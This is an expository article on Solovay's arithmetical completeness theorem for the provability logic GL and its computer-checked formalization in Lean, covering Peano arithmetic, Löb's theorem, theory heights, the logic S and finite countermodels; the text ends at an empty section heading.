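# Formalizing Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem for provability logic

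## Peano arithmetic, provability logic and proof assistants

Provability logic studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It uses the notation of modal logic, but □A means "A is provable" instead of the usual "necessarily A". Its central result is the arithmetical completeness theorem, from Solovay's *Provability interpretations of modal logic* (1976). The theorem connects Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, with GL, a modal logic whose axioms fit on a few lines. Roughly, GL proves a modal formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every statement about its own provability that has the form of that formula. For almost fifty years the proof existed only in prose. Saitou and Noguchi finished the first fully computer-checked version in April 2025 and describe it in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026).

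### Peano arithmetic and its codes

The language of Peano arithmetic (PA) is small. It has a name for zero, symbols for successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. Its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … and over nothing else. A few axioms fix how the operations behave, for instance that x + 0 = x. The others are instances of induction:

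φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x)

Every formula φ(x) of the language yields one such axiom, so PA has infinitely many. A machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. A machine can also check proofs, because a proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule of logic. The notation PA ⊢ A means that A has a proof in PA, and PA ⊬ A means that it does not.

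Since PA is about numbers, its sentences cannot mention sentences or proofs directly. Gödel got around this in 1931 by coding them as numbers. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the successor sign ′ has the number 2 and the equality sign has the number 5. The expression "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every number has only one factorization into primes, codes can also be turned back into expressions. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, PA's name for the number one. Proofs are finite lists of formulas and are coded by the same method. Many other codings would work as well. This freedom makes it harder to carry one out in detail, and Saitou and Noguchi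 list the lack of a canonical choice among the main difficulties of their work.

The code of a sentence A is written ⌜A⌝. Once formulas and proofs are numbers, "x is the code of a formula" and "z follows from x and y by modus ponens" are properties of numbers, and formulas of arithmetic can define them. Step by step one arrives at a formula Prf(x, y), true exactly when x codes a PA-proof of the sentence with code y. The provability predicate of PA puts a quantifier in front:

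Prov(y) := ∃x Prf(x, y)

Under the coding above, Prov(2430) is a very long but ordinary sentence about adding and multiplying numbers. It is true exactly when PA proves 0 = 0.

Prov(2430) is also a Σ₁ sentence, a kind of sentence that matters throughout the subject. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "some number x passes the check", where the check is a calculation that always ends. (Technically, every quantifier inside the check is bounded.) "Some number x satisfies x × x = 1369" is a true Σ₁ sentence, since 37 passes. "For some positive number y, 2 × y × y is a perfect square" is a false one, because √2 is irrational.

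If a Σ₁ sentence is true, a search through 0, 1, 2, … eventually finds a number that passes, and PA can reproduce the calculation that confirms it. PA therefore proves every true Σ₁ sentence. So do much weaker theories. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, state this for elementary arithmetic, which has axioms for exponentiation and induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. If a Σ₁ sentence is false, the search goes on forever, and refuting the sentence takes a general argument. PA has such an argument for the sentence about √2, but not for some other false Σ₁ sentences. Still, PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence, and logicians call a theory with this property Σ₁-sound.

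### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝) is true exactly when no number codes a PA-proof of a contradiction, in other words when PA is consistent. Its usual abbreviation is Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent PA cannot prove it:

If PA is consistent, then PA ⊬ Con(PA).

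So Prov(⌜⊥⌝) is a false Σ₁ sentence that PA cannot refute. The theorem concerns only proofs in PA, and some stronger systems can prove that PA is consistent. Saitou and Noguchi, for example, prove the Σ₁-soundness of PA, and hence its consistency, in the proof assistant Lean.

Löb's theorem generalizes this. Anyone who trusts PA believes, for each sentence A, that if PA proves A then A is true. One might expect PA to prove these harmless-looking implications as well. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it almost never does:

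If PA ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then PA ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A only if it already proves A. When A is ⊥, this implication expresses Con(PA). So if PA proves Con(PA), it also proves ⊥, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

*On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (Nogina, 2014) explains that "provable" does not imply "true" inside PA because the axioms of PA cannot rule out nonstandard numbers. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the axiom Prov(⌜⊥⌝) to PA produces a consistent theory, and every consistent theory of this kind has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In that model, some element x satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of ⊥", yet ⊥ is false there. This element is a nonstandard number, which comes after all of 0, 1, 2, … and codes no actual proof.

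PA can also carry out the argument for Löb's theorem itself. The result is a version in which both the assumption and the conclusion are sentences of arithmetic:

PA ⊢ Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝) → A⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝)

### The logic GL

Lines like this last one are hard to read, and almost everything in them is scaffolding. Modal notation throws the scaffolding away. Modal formulas consist of variables p, q, r, …, the contradiction symbol ⊥, the implication arrow and the box □. The other connectives are abbreviations: ¬A, for example, is A → ⊥. The logic GL, short for Gödel–Löb, has these axioms, for all modal formulas A and B:

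- every tautology of propositional logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

It has two rules:

- modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B;
- necessitation: from A, infer □A.

Necessitation applies only to theorems of GL. If A is a theorem, so is □A, but this does not make p → □p a theorem. That formula would mean that PA proves every truth.

Many presentations list one more axiom, □A → □□A, and comparing them can be confusing. Nogina includes it, while Becker and Sierra Miranda leave it out. The logic is the same either way, because the formula follows from the rest. The trick is to apply Löb's axiom to B = A ∧ □A:

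1. If A and □B both hold, then so does □A (B implies A, and □ distributes), and therefore B holds. So GL proves A → (□B → B).
2. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □A → □(□B → B).
3. Löb's axiom gives □(□B → B) → □B.
4. B implies □A, so □B implies □□A. Putting the steps together gives □A → □□A.

Saitou and Noguchi find deriving the formula in the bare proof system a tedious puzzle, so they adopt it as an axiom. This is a sensible shortcut, and it does no harm as long as the arithmetical counterpart is proved.

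Reading a few formulas aloud as claims about PA is the quickest way to get used to GL.

The formula just derived, □p → □□p, means that if PA proves p, then PA proves that PA proves p. This is plausible because "PA proves p" is a Σ₁ sentence and PA proves all true Σ₁ sentences.

The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ expresses the second incompleteness theorem, that if PA does not prove a contradiction, then it does not prove its own consistency. The formula follows in GL from Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is the same formula as ¬□⊥, the axiom becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥, whose contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥.

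The formula □p → p means that if PA proves p, then p is true. This holds for every sentence p when viewed from outside PA, but the formula is not a theorem of GL, and adding it as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. Taking ⊥ for p gives □⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation then gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom gives □⊥, and modus ponens with □⊥ → ⊥ gives ⊥.

Unlike most familiar modal logics, GL does not contain □p → p. Logics of necessity and knowledge normally contain it because whatever is necessary or known is true.

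### What Solovay's theorem states

A realization f translates modal formulas into sentences of arithmetic. It assigns a sentence to each variable and extends to all formulas by taking f(⊥) to be ⊥, f(A → B) to be f(A) → f(B), and f(□A) to be Prov(⌜f(A)⌝). For example, if f(p) is the sentence "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", then f(□p → □□p) expresses that if PA proves f(p), then PA also proves that f(p) is provable. Other realizations assign different sentences to p, so a modal formula is a template with infinitely many instances, and a "general law" of provability is a template for which PA proves every instance.

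Solovay's theorem is an equivalence:

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f.

The theorem's two directions are very different, and Becker and Sierra Miranda credit them to different people. They credit Löb with soundness, which says that if GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) under every realization f. The proof checks that PA obeys each axiom and rule of GL. The arithmetized version of Löb's theorem handles Löb's axiom. The remaining laws of provability are more intuitive, though not all of them are easy to prove.

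Solovay's own contribution was completeness, which says that if GL does not prove A, then there is a realization f for which PA does not prove f(A). Checking a list of laws cannot establish this, because the proof must produce sentences f(p), f(q) and so on for each of the infinitely many formulas that GL does not prove. Completeness rules out that GL is correct but misses some law of provability that the modal language can express.

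The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows how a fact about GL yields an undecidable sentence of arithmetic. GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so by the completeness half of Solovay's theorem there is a sentence S for which PA does not prove Prov(⌜S⌝) ∨ Prov(⌜¬S⌝). PA therefore proves neither S nor ¬S, because if it proved either one, it would also prove that the sentence is provable, and hence the disjunction.

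If GL does not prove A, then some instance of A is unprovable in PA, though that instance may still be true. For example, ¬□⊥ contains no variables, so all its realizations are the same sentence, Con(PA). That sentence is true but PA does not prove it, so GL does not prove ¬□⊥. GL describes what PA can prove about provability. The true principles about provability in PA form a larger logic, for which Solovay found a separate completeness theorem. In the theorem for GL, the realization f may depend on A. A stronger theorem, which Sevilla Molina states as uniform arithmetical completeness in *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, gives a single realization that works for all formulas.

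Part of the theorem's appeal is that PA is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. GL is decidable, as Solovay announced in the abstract of the 1976 paper, so a computer can determine whether PA proves every instance of a given propositional law of provability. Once the modal formulas may contain quantifiers, the valid principles have no reasonable axiom system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result that Vardanyan proved in 1986.

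Solovay's theorem also holds for theories other than PA. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) gives it for any Σ₁-sound theory that extends IΣ₁, the fragment of PA that allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas, though the exact hypotheses need some care.

### How the theorem came about

In 1933 Gödel published a paper on intuitionistic logic in which he treated provability as a modal operator. His modal logic, now called S4, has the axiom □F → F. Necessitation turns this into □(□F → F), which for F = ⊥ would mean that PA proves its own consistency. Gödel saw that S4 therefore could not be the logic of provability in PA. According to Nogina, this left open the problems of finding a notion of provability that fits S4 and finding the modal logic that fits provability in PA. GL solves the second problem, and Artemov solved the first in 1995 with a logic that has explicit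 terms for proofs.

Löb's theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence B that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ B ↔ Prov(⌜B⌝). Löb showed in 1955 that it does, because PA proves B whenever it proves Prov(⌜B⌝) → B. In the same paper, he isolated three simple conditions on the provability predicate that suffice for the proof. They look so much like modal axioms that it is a little surprising how long the logic took to appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smiley was the first to write Löb's principle as a modal formula, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics.

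The other ingredient came from pure modal logic, where Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that any formula GL does not prove fails in some finite tree of "possible worlds". Segerberg did not know of GL's arithmetical meaning; Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the same result independently. Solovay imitated such a tree with sentences of arithmetic, so that the formula's failure in the tree gives a sentence that PA does not prove. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) describes this as still the main strategy for proving arithmetical completeness theorems.

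### Proof assistants, and two meanings of "formalize"

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. Well-known proof assistants include Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light, Agda and Lean. Hardly anyone writes out every step by hand. Users rely on tactics, which are programs that fill in routine parts of a proof. A tactic can be large and sophisticated, and can contain many bugs.

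The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, checks every finished proof against the basic rules. If a buggy tactic produces a wrong proof, the kernel rejects it, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not the tactics or the person who used them.

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as written. It cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended, so if the definition of Prov contains a mistake, the kernel will still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry". A theorem is sorry-free if neither its own proof nor anything it relies on has such a gap.

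Formalizing a proof means writing it in a proof assistant so that a computer checks it. Arithmetizing means expressing statements about formulas and proofs as statements about numbers, inside arithmetic, as the predicate Prov does. Logicians have long used "formalize" for arithmetizing too, and the arithmetized version of Löb's theorem is usually called "formalized Löb's theorem". Saitou and Noguchi avoid the ambiguity by calling the work with a computer "mechanizing", so they describe their project, which formalizes an arithmetization in the sense used here, as "mechanizing formalized mathematics".

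Proving Solovay's theorem requires reasoning both about PA and inside PA, as a small example shows. "PA ⊢ 0 = 0" is a statement in Lean, with a proof that the kernel checks. Prov(2430) is a sentence of PA, which in Lean is a piece of data, a formula built from symbols. "PA ⊢ Prov(2430)" is again a statement in Lean, this time about a PA-proof of a sentence about PA-proofs. With □A → □□A the nesting goes one level deeper, since the reasoning about proofs of sentences about proofs must be carried out inside PA. Doing this directly means working in a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system, which Saitou and Noguchi judged to be hardly practical.

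## Stating the theorem in a form a machine can check

Solovay's theorem can be stated in one line on paper. Stating it in Lean requires defining every term, including "formula" and "proves". Most of these definitions are routine, but a few involve choices that affect whether the theorem is true.

### Realizations, interpretations and PL_T(U)

In Saitou and Noguchi's Lean code, the variables of modal formulas can come from any type α. If α is the type of natural numbers, there are infinitely many variables. If α is empty, only formulas without variables remain, such as ¬□⊥.

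A realization is now a function f from α to sentences of arithmetic. Extending f to all modal formulas is a separate step, which Saitou and Noguchi call interpretation. The result is f_T(A), where T is the theory whose provability predicate replaces the box. For instance, f_T(□p → p) is the sentence Prov_T(⌜f(p)⌝) → f(p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses "realization" for the whole translation and gives "interpretation" as another name for it.

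The step for the box needs the most care. The Lean code defines a provability predicate for T broadly, as any formula 𝔅(x) such that the base theory proves 𝔅(⌜σ⌝) whenever T proves σ. The formula x = x qualifies, because it holds of every number. It also satisfies all three of Löb's conditions, so every theorem of GL is a law for it. But □⊥ is also a law for it, and GL does not prove □⊥, so completeness fails for this predicate.

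Rosser's predicate is a less contrived example. Under this predicate, x counts as a proof of σ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬σ. When T is consistent, this restriction excludes nothing, so Rosser's predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as the standard one. But it has the wrong logic, because T proves that ⊥ has no proof in Rosser's sense, which makes ¬□⊥ a law.

The theorem can specify its provability predicate in two ways. Saitou and Noguchi state it for the standard predicate, which follows the definition of a proof step by step. Becker and Sierra Miranda instead state it for all predicates with certain properties. Their list includes Löb's conditions. Rosser's predicate must fail at least one of these, since otherwise the second incompleteness theorem would apply to it. The weaker form of the list also requires that T not prove □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ with n boxes in front) for any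 n, which excludes the predicate x = x. This version of the theorem does not depend on any coding, but applying it to PA still requires constructing a predicate and checking that it has the listed properties.

With the standard predicate fixed, one definition covers both of Solovay's theorems:

PL_T(U) = the set of modal formulas A such that U ⊢ f_T(A) for every realization f

PL_T(U) is called the provability logic of T relative to U. According to Japaridze and de Jongh's *The Logic of Provability* (1998), Artemov and Visser proposed it independently around 1980. The order of T and U matters because the box is interpreted as provability in T, while the resulting sentences must be proved in U. For example, PA proves Prov_IΣ₁(⌜A⌝) → A for every sentence A, so □p → p is in PL_IΣ₁(PA). The same formula is not in PL_PA(IΣ₁). If it were, taking f(p) to be ⊥ would show that IΣ₁ proves Con(PA),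 which even PA does not prove.

### The Lean statement for PA

In Solovay's theorem for PA, both theories are PA:

```
theorem LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic :
    @LogicGL α = (PA.provabilityLogic)
```

The first line is only a label, and the statement comes after the colon. On the left, `@LogicGL α` is the set of modal formulas with variables from α that have a proof from the axioms and rules of GL. (The @ sign just allows α to appear explicitly.) On the right, `PA.provabilityLogic` abbreviates PL_PA(PA). Two sets are equal if they have the same members, so unfolding the definitions gives, for every modal formula A:

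GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f_PA(A) for every function f from α to arithmetical sentences.

The equality therefore combines both halves of the theorem, soundness (the inclusion from left to right) and completeness (the inclusion from right to left).

PA also needs a definition. Saitou and Noguchi use a language with the symbols 0, 1, +, · and <, and write x + 1 instead of using a successor symbol. This changes what the sentences look like but makes no difference to the theorem.

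The line for PA shows no hypotheses. The version for an arbitrary theory T has three:

```
[T.Δ₁]    [IΣ₁ ≼ T]    [T.SoundOnHierarchy Σ 1]
```

The conditions in square brackets require that a Δ₁ formula defines the axioms of T, that T proves everything IΣ₁ proves, and that T is Σ₁-sound. Lean tries to fill in bracketed conditions automatically from earlier results. Saitou and Noguchi proved all three for PA separately, so the PA theorem does not have to list them.

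### What fails without each hypothesis

A formula is Δ₁ if both it and its negation are equivalent to Σ₁ formulas. A program can then decide whether the formula holds of a given number by searching for a confirmation and a refutation at the same time. The theorem requires such a formula for the axioms of T because checking a proof includes checking which lines are axioms. Without one, Prov_T cannot be built in the standard way. True arithmetic (TA), the set of all true arithmetical sentences, has no such formula, since by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines it. Statements about PL_TA(TA) are therefore meaningless rather than false, and Lean rejects the expression.

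Craig's trick is a workaround for theories whose axioms a program can list but not decide. If the program outputs σ at step n, the new theory has as its axiom the conjunction σ ∧ σ ∧ … ∧ σ with n copies. Both theories prove the same sentences. We can check whether a sentence is an axiom of the new theory by counting the copies and running the program for that many steps. Saitou and Noguchi carried this out in Lean. Solovay's theorem then applies to the new theory, with a provability predicate built from the new axioms.

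T is required to extend IΣ₁ so that it can prove the laws of provability. The theory R₀, whose axioms are mostly facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, is strong enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but too weak to prove these laws. For example, the distribution axiom of GL corresponds to the general claim that any proof of A → B and any proof of A combine into a proof of B, which does not follow from facts about particular numbers. IΣ₁ is a convenient choice, but de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna showed in 1991 that a weaker theory, elementary arithmetic, is enough. The question is open for some still weaker theories.

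Only completeness requires Σ₁-soundness. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) satisfies the other two hypotheses and is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves the false Σ₁ sentence that PA is inconsistent. Every theorem of GL is still a law for this theory, but there are also other laws, and the theory's height determines exactly which.

### The height of a theory

The height of T, written hgt(T), is the least n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, where the boxes stand for T's own provability. If there is no such n, the height is ω. Since □⁰⊥ is just ⊥, the inconsistent theories are the ones of height 0. Visser proved in 1981 that the height determines the provability logic completely:

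PL_T(T) = GL + □^hgt(T)⊥

Here GL + □ⁿ⊥ is GL with □ⁿ⊥ as an extra axiom, or GL itself when the height is ω. This theorem is the main result Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean, and the statement for PA is a corollary.

Suppose that PA proves □ⁿ⊥ for some n above 0. This sentence is Σ₁, so it is true by Σ₁-soundness, which means that PA proves □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. Repeating this step n times shows that PA proves ⊥, which it does not. PA therefore has height ω, and its provability logic is GL. The same argument works for any Σ₁-sound theory.

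Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). One of its axioms states that PA proves ⊥. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, and T proves this, so T proves that T proves ⊥, written □⊥ in modal notation. Since T is consistent, it does not prove ⊥, so its height is 1.

The provability logic of this theory is GL + □⊥, which is almost trivial. A contradiction implies everything, so once □⊥ is a law, □A is a law for every formula A. A formula is therefore a law exactly when replacing each of its outermost boxed parts with "true" leaves a propositional tautology. For example, □p ∨ q is a law, but □p → p is not, because it reduces to p.

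Σ₁-soundness guarantees height ω, but some theories of height ω are not Σ₁-sound. An example is PA + ¬Con(ZF), where ZF is the standard axiom system for set theory, assumed here to be consistent. The added axiom is a false Σ₁ sentence. Suppose that the theory nevertheless had finite height n:

1. The theory PA + ¬Con(ZF) would prove its own version of □ⁿ⊥.
2. The added axiom is Σ₁, so the theory proves that PA proves it too. Inside the theory, provability in PA + ¬Con(ZF) and provability in PA are therefore equivalent, and the theory would also prove □ⁿ⊥ with the boxes read as provability in PA.
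3. Turned around, this means that PA proves Con(ZF) from the assumption that □ⁿ⊥ is false for PA.
4. ZF proves that assumption, because it proves that all theorems of PA are true. ZF would then prove Con(ZF), against the second incompleteness theorem.

So this theory has height ω and its provability logic is GL, even though it proves a false statement about ZF. The formula with hgt(T) covers this case, unlike the version that assumes Σ₁-soundness.

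Japaridze and de Jongh use a second definition of height, in which T has height n if ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true and ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is false. The two definitions agree because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true exactly when T proves □ⁿ⊥. More importantly, the height depends on the provability predicate as well as on the theory. Beklemishev showed that, for each n above 0, any consistent theory that is not Σ₁-sound has a provability predicate that gives it height n. The Lean code therefore treats height as a property of a provability predicate, and "the height of T" means the height of T's standard provability predicate.

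### One realization for each formula, or one for all

The equation PL_PA(PA) = GL hides an order of quantifiers. Written out, its completeness half is:

For every A that GL does not prove, there is an f such that PA ⊬ f(A).

The uniform version exchanges the two quantifiers:

There is an f such that, for every A that GL does not prove, PA ⊬ f(A).

A single f must now make f(A) unprovable in PA for every non-theorem A of GL, so the sentences f(p), f(q), … must have no provable relation to each other or to provability beyond what GL requires. Familiar sentences do not meet this requirement. For example, if f(p) is Con(PA), then PA proves f(p ↔ ¬□⊥), although GL does not prove p ↔ ¬□⊥.

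For a finite number of non-theorems, the ordinary version is enough. If GL proves neither A nor B, it does not prove □A ∨ □B, so the ordinary theorem supplies an f for which PA does not prove f(□A ∨ □B). This f works for both formulas, because if PA proved f(A), it would also prove Prov(⌜f(A)⌝) and hence f(□A ∨ □B), and the same goes for f(B). Longer finite lists work in the same way. The argument does not extend to all non-theorems together, because there are infinitely many of them and a formula is finite.

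Several logicians, among them Montagna, Artemov, Visser, Boolos and Avron, proved the uniform version between 1979 and 1984. It also follows from a later theorem of Shavrukov. He showed that a set of modal formulas has the form {A : PA ⊢ f(A)} for a single f exactly when a program can list the set, the set is consistent and closed under derivation in GL, it contains A whenever it contains □A, and it contains □A or □B whenever it contains □A ∨ □B. The theorems of GL satisfy these conditions.

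In Lean, the uniform version must be stated separately, roughly as `∃ f, ∀ A, A ∈ LogicGL ↔ T ⊢ f T A`. No equation about PL_T(T) can express it, because the definition of PL_T(U) already contains "for every f". Saitou and Noguchi include the statement, but its proof still contains a `sorry`.

### Solovay's second theorem and the logic S

Solovay's second theorem axiomatizes the true principles about provability in PA, including those that PA does not prove, such as ¬□⊥. In the notation above, these principles form PL_PA(TA), where U is true arithmetic (TA). The notation still makes sense even though TA has no Δ₁ definition, because only T needs one.

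The logic S contains every theorem of GL and the formula □A → A for every A. Its rules are modus ponens and substitution, which allows replacing variables by formulas. Solovay proved that if all theorems of T are true, then PL_T(TA) = S. In other words:

S ⊢ A if and only if f_T(A) is true for every realization f.

S must not have the rule of necessitation, because adding □A → A to GL's axioms while keeping the rule makes the system inconsistent. Without the rule, S can contain both ¬□⊥ and ¬□¬□⊥. Interpreted in PA, these mean that PA is consistent and that PA does not prove its own consistency, both of which are true.

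The theorem requires more of T than Σ₁-soundness. If T proves any false sentence, then taking it for f(p) makes f_T(□p → p) false, and S is too strong. Beklemishev worked out in 1989 what happens in every case. Japaridze and de Jongh state the result for theories that extend PA:

| Theory T | PL_T(T) | Axioms to add to GL for PL_T(TA) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, such as PA | GL | □A → A |
| Σ₁-sound but not sound | GL | ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) |
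| Height ω but not Σ₁-sound, such as PA + ¬Con(ZF) | GL | ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n |
| Height 1, such as PA + ¬Con(PA) | GL + □⊥ | ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ |

Like S, the logics in the last column lack the necessitation rule. The first three kinds of theory all have GL as their own provability logic and differ only in which principles about them are true.

### Reducing S to GL

A proof in S may use □B → B for any formulas B, including long ones that have nothing to do with the formula to be proved. It turns out that a few instances always suffice:

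S ⊢ A if and only if GL ⊢ ⋀(□B → B) → A

The conjunction ⋀ runs over the formulas □B that occur as parts of A. For example, p → □p would mean that every true sentence is provable. Its only boxed part is □p, so S proves p → □p exactly when GL proves (□p → p) → (p → □p). GL does not prove this, so by Solovay's second theorem some true sentence is unprovable in PA. Since GL is decidable, this reduction from S to GL makes S decidable too. Saitou and Noguchi also rely on the reduction in their Lean proof of the second theorem.

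The direction from right to left is immediate, because S contains every □B → B. Japaridze and de Jongh give a neat proof of the other direction, using finite GL-models. Such a model consists of finitely many worlds, each of which makes some of the variables true. A transitive relation determines which worlds are accessible from which, and no world is accessible from itself. □B is true at a world if B is true at all worlds accessible from it. The proof uses the facts that theorems of GL are true at every world and that any non-theorem is false at the root of some model, the root being a world from which all the others are accessible.

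Suppose GL does not prove ⋀(□B → B) → A. Then some model has a root where A is false and □B → B is true for every subformula □B of A. Suppose also, for a contradiction, that S proves A using □C₁ → C₁, …, □Cₖ → Cₖ.

1. Add a new root below the old one. All the old worlds are accessible from it, and it makes the same variables true as the old root.
2. The new root agrees with the old one on every part of A. Only the boxed parts need checking. If □B is true at the old root, then B is true at all worlds above it, and because □B → B holds there, B is true at the old root as well. So □B is also true at the new root. The converse is clear, since every world accessible from the old root is accessible from the new one. A is therefore false at the new root.
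3. Repeat this until there are k + 1 new roots. With each addition, a formula □Cᵢ can change from true to false but never back, because the accessible worlds only increase. There are k such formulas and k + 1 additions, so at least one addition changes none of them.
4. Consider the root just before that addition. If □Cᵢ is true there, it is also true at the next root, from which this one is accessible, so Cᵢ is true at this one. All k implications □Cᵢ → Cᵢ therefore hold at it.
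5. GL proves A from these k implications, so A is true at this root. But step 2 made A false at every root in the sequence, which is a contradiction.

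## Producing the finite countermodel

The completeness half of Solovay's theorem starts with a modal formula A that GL does not prove, and it must supply a realization f for which PA does not prove f(A). For a single formula, a good guess may be enough. Consider

□(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q)

As a claim about PA, this means that if PA proves a disjunction, it proves one of the two parts. Taking Con(PA) for p and ¬Con(PA) for q gives a counterexample, since PA proves the disjunction but neither part. PA does not prove this instance of the formula either. PA proves that the disjunction is provable, so if it proved the instance, it would also prove that one of the parts is provable, which is a false Σ₁ sentence.

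For every formula A that GL does not prove, Solovay's method builds the realization from a finite GL-model in which A is false. Finding that model is purely a problem in modal logic.

### Truth at a world

The reduction of S to GL already used finite GL-models. In these models, w ≺ v means that world v is accessible from world w. The relation ≺ is transitive (if w ≺ v and v ≺ u, then w ≺ u) and irreflexive (never w ≺ w). A formula □B is true at w if B is true at every v with w ≺ v, and the other connectives follow their usual truth tables at each world. So if no world is accessible from w, every boxed formula is true at w, even □⊥.

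The formula above fails in a model with three worlds. The only accessibility relations are from world 1 to worlds 2 and 3. The variable p is true only at world 2, and q is true only at world 3.

| Formula | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | false | true | false |
| q | false | false | true |
| p ∨ q | false | true | true |
| □(p ∨ q) | true | true | true |
| □p | false | true | true |
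| □q | false | true | true |
| □p ∨ □q | false | true | true |
| □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) | false | true | true |

At world 1, □(p ∨ q) is true because p ∨ q is true at both 2 and 3. But □p is false because p is false at 3, and □q is false because q is false at 2. The values of p and q at world 1 don't matter, since both variables occur only inside boxes.

### Why Löb's axiom holds in these models

Löb's axiom, □(□B → B) → □B, is true at every world of every finite GL-model. The lecture notes for MIT's *Logic II* course (2004) prove this as follows. Suppose □B is false at w. Then B is false at some world accessible from w. From there, we keep moving to accessible worlds where B is false for as long as possible. The path never returns to an earlier world, because transitivity would then make that world accessible from itself. Since the model is finite, the path stops at some world v.

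B is false at v but true at every world accessible from v. So □B is true at v, and □B → B is false there. Since w ≺ v by transitivity, □(□B → B) is false at w. The axiom is therefore true at every world.

The argument fails if a world is accessible from itself or if the model contains an infinite chain. For example, let the worlds be 0, 1, 2, … with w ≺ v whenever w < v, and let p be false everywhere. Then □p is false everywhere, so □p → p is true everywhere, and Löb's axiom fails at every world. The axiom also fails in a model with a single world that is accessible from itself, if p is false there. In general, Löb's axiom holds under every assignment of truth values exactly when the relation is transitive and has no infinite chain w₀ ≺ w₁ ≺ w₂ ≺ …. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* includes a formal proof of this.

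The other axioms of GL are also true at every world, and the rules preserve this property. So a formula that is false at some world of a finite GL-model is not a theorem of GL. The table above shows such a world for □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q), so GL does not prove this formula.

### Adding a root and unraveling into a tree

Conversely, by Segerberg's completeness theorem, if GL does not prove A, then A is false at some world of some finite GL-model. Solovay's construction also needs the model to have a root at which A is false, because it follows a path that starts just below the root and moves only to accessible worlds.

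We can choose the countermodel so that A is false at its root. If A is false at w, we can restrict the model to w and the worlds accessible from it. Because accessibility is transitive, every world accessible from a remaining world also remains. The truth of a formula at a world depends only on that world and the worlds accessible from it, so A is still false at w, which is now the root.

The deletion matters for the version of the theorem with theory heights. The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain of steps from it, and □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the worlds of rank below n. If a theory has finite height n, its provability logic is GL + □ⁿ⊥, so a countermodel for it must make □ⁿ⊥ true at the root. The rank of the root, which is the height of the model, must therefore be below n. Unrelated worlds left in the model could have a higher rank.

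The three-world model has height 1, so it works for every theory of height 2 or more. For PA + ¬Con(PA), which has height 1, only single-world models qualify, and □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) is true in all of them.

Some versions of the proof also require the model to be a tree, which means that if a world is accessible from two different worlds, one of those two is accessible from the other. A diamond, where 2 and 3 are accessible from 1, and 4 is accessible from all three, is not a tree. Unraveling turns any rooted model into a tree. The new worlds are the chains of steps that start at the root, a chain is accessible from every shorter chain that it extends, and each variable has the same value at a chain as at the chain's last world. The diamond has six chains: 1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–2–4 and 1–3–4.

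A formula is true at a chain exactly when it is true at the chain's last world. This holds for boxed formulas because the worlds accessible from the last world are exactly the last worlds of the chains that extend this one. The new model is finite because no chain repeats a world.

Saitou and Noguchi list completeness for rooted models and for trees among the requirements of the arithmetical proof. The University of Pennsylvania lecture slides *Gödel-Löb Provability Logic* (2017) go directly from a rooted countermodel to Solovay's construction, so a formalizer can probably skip completeness for trees.

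### Maximal consistent sets in HOL Light

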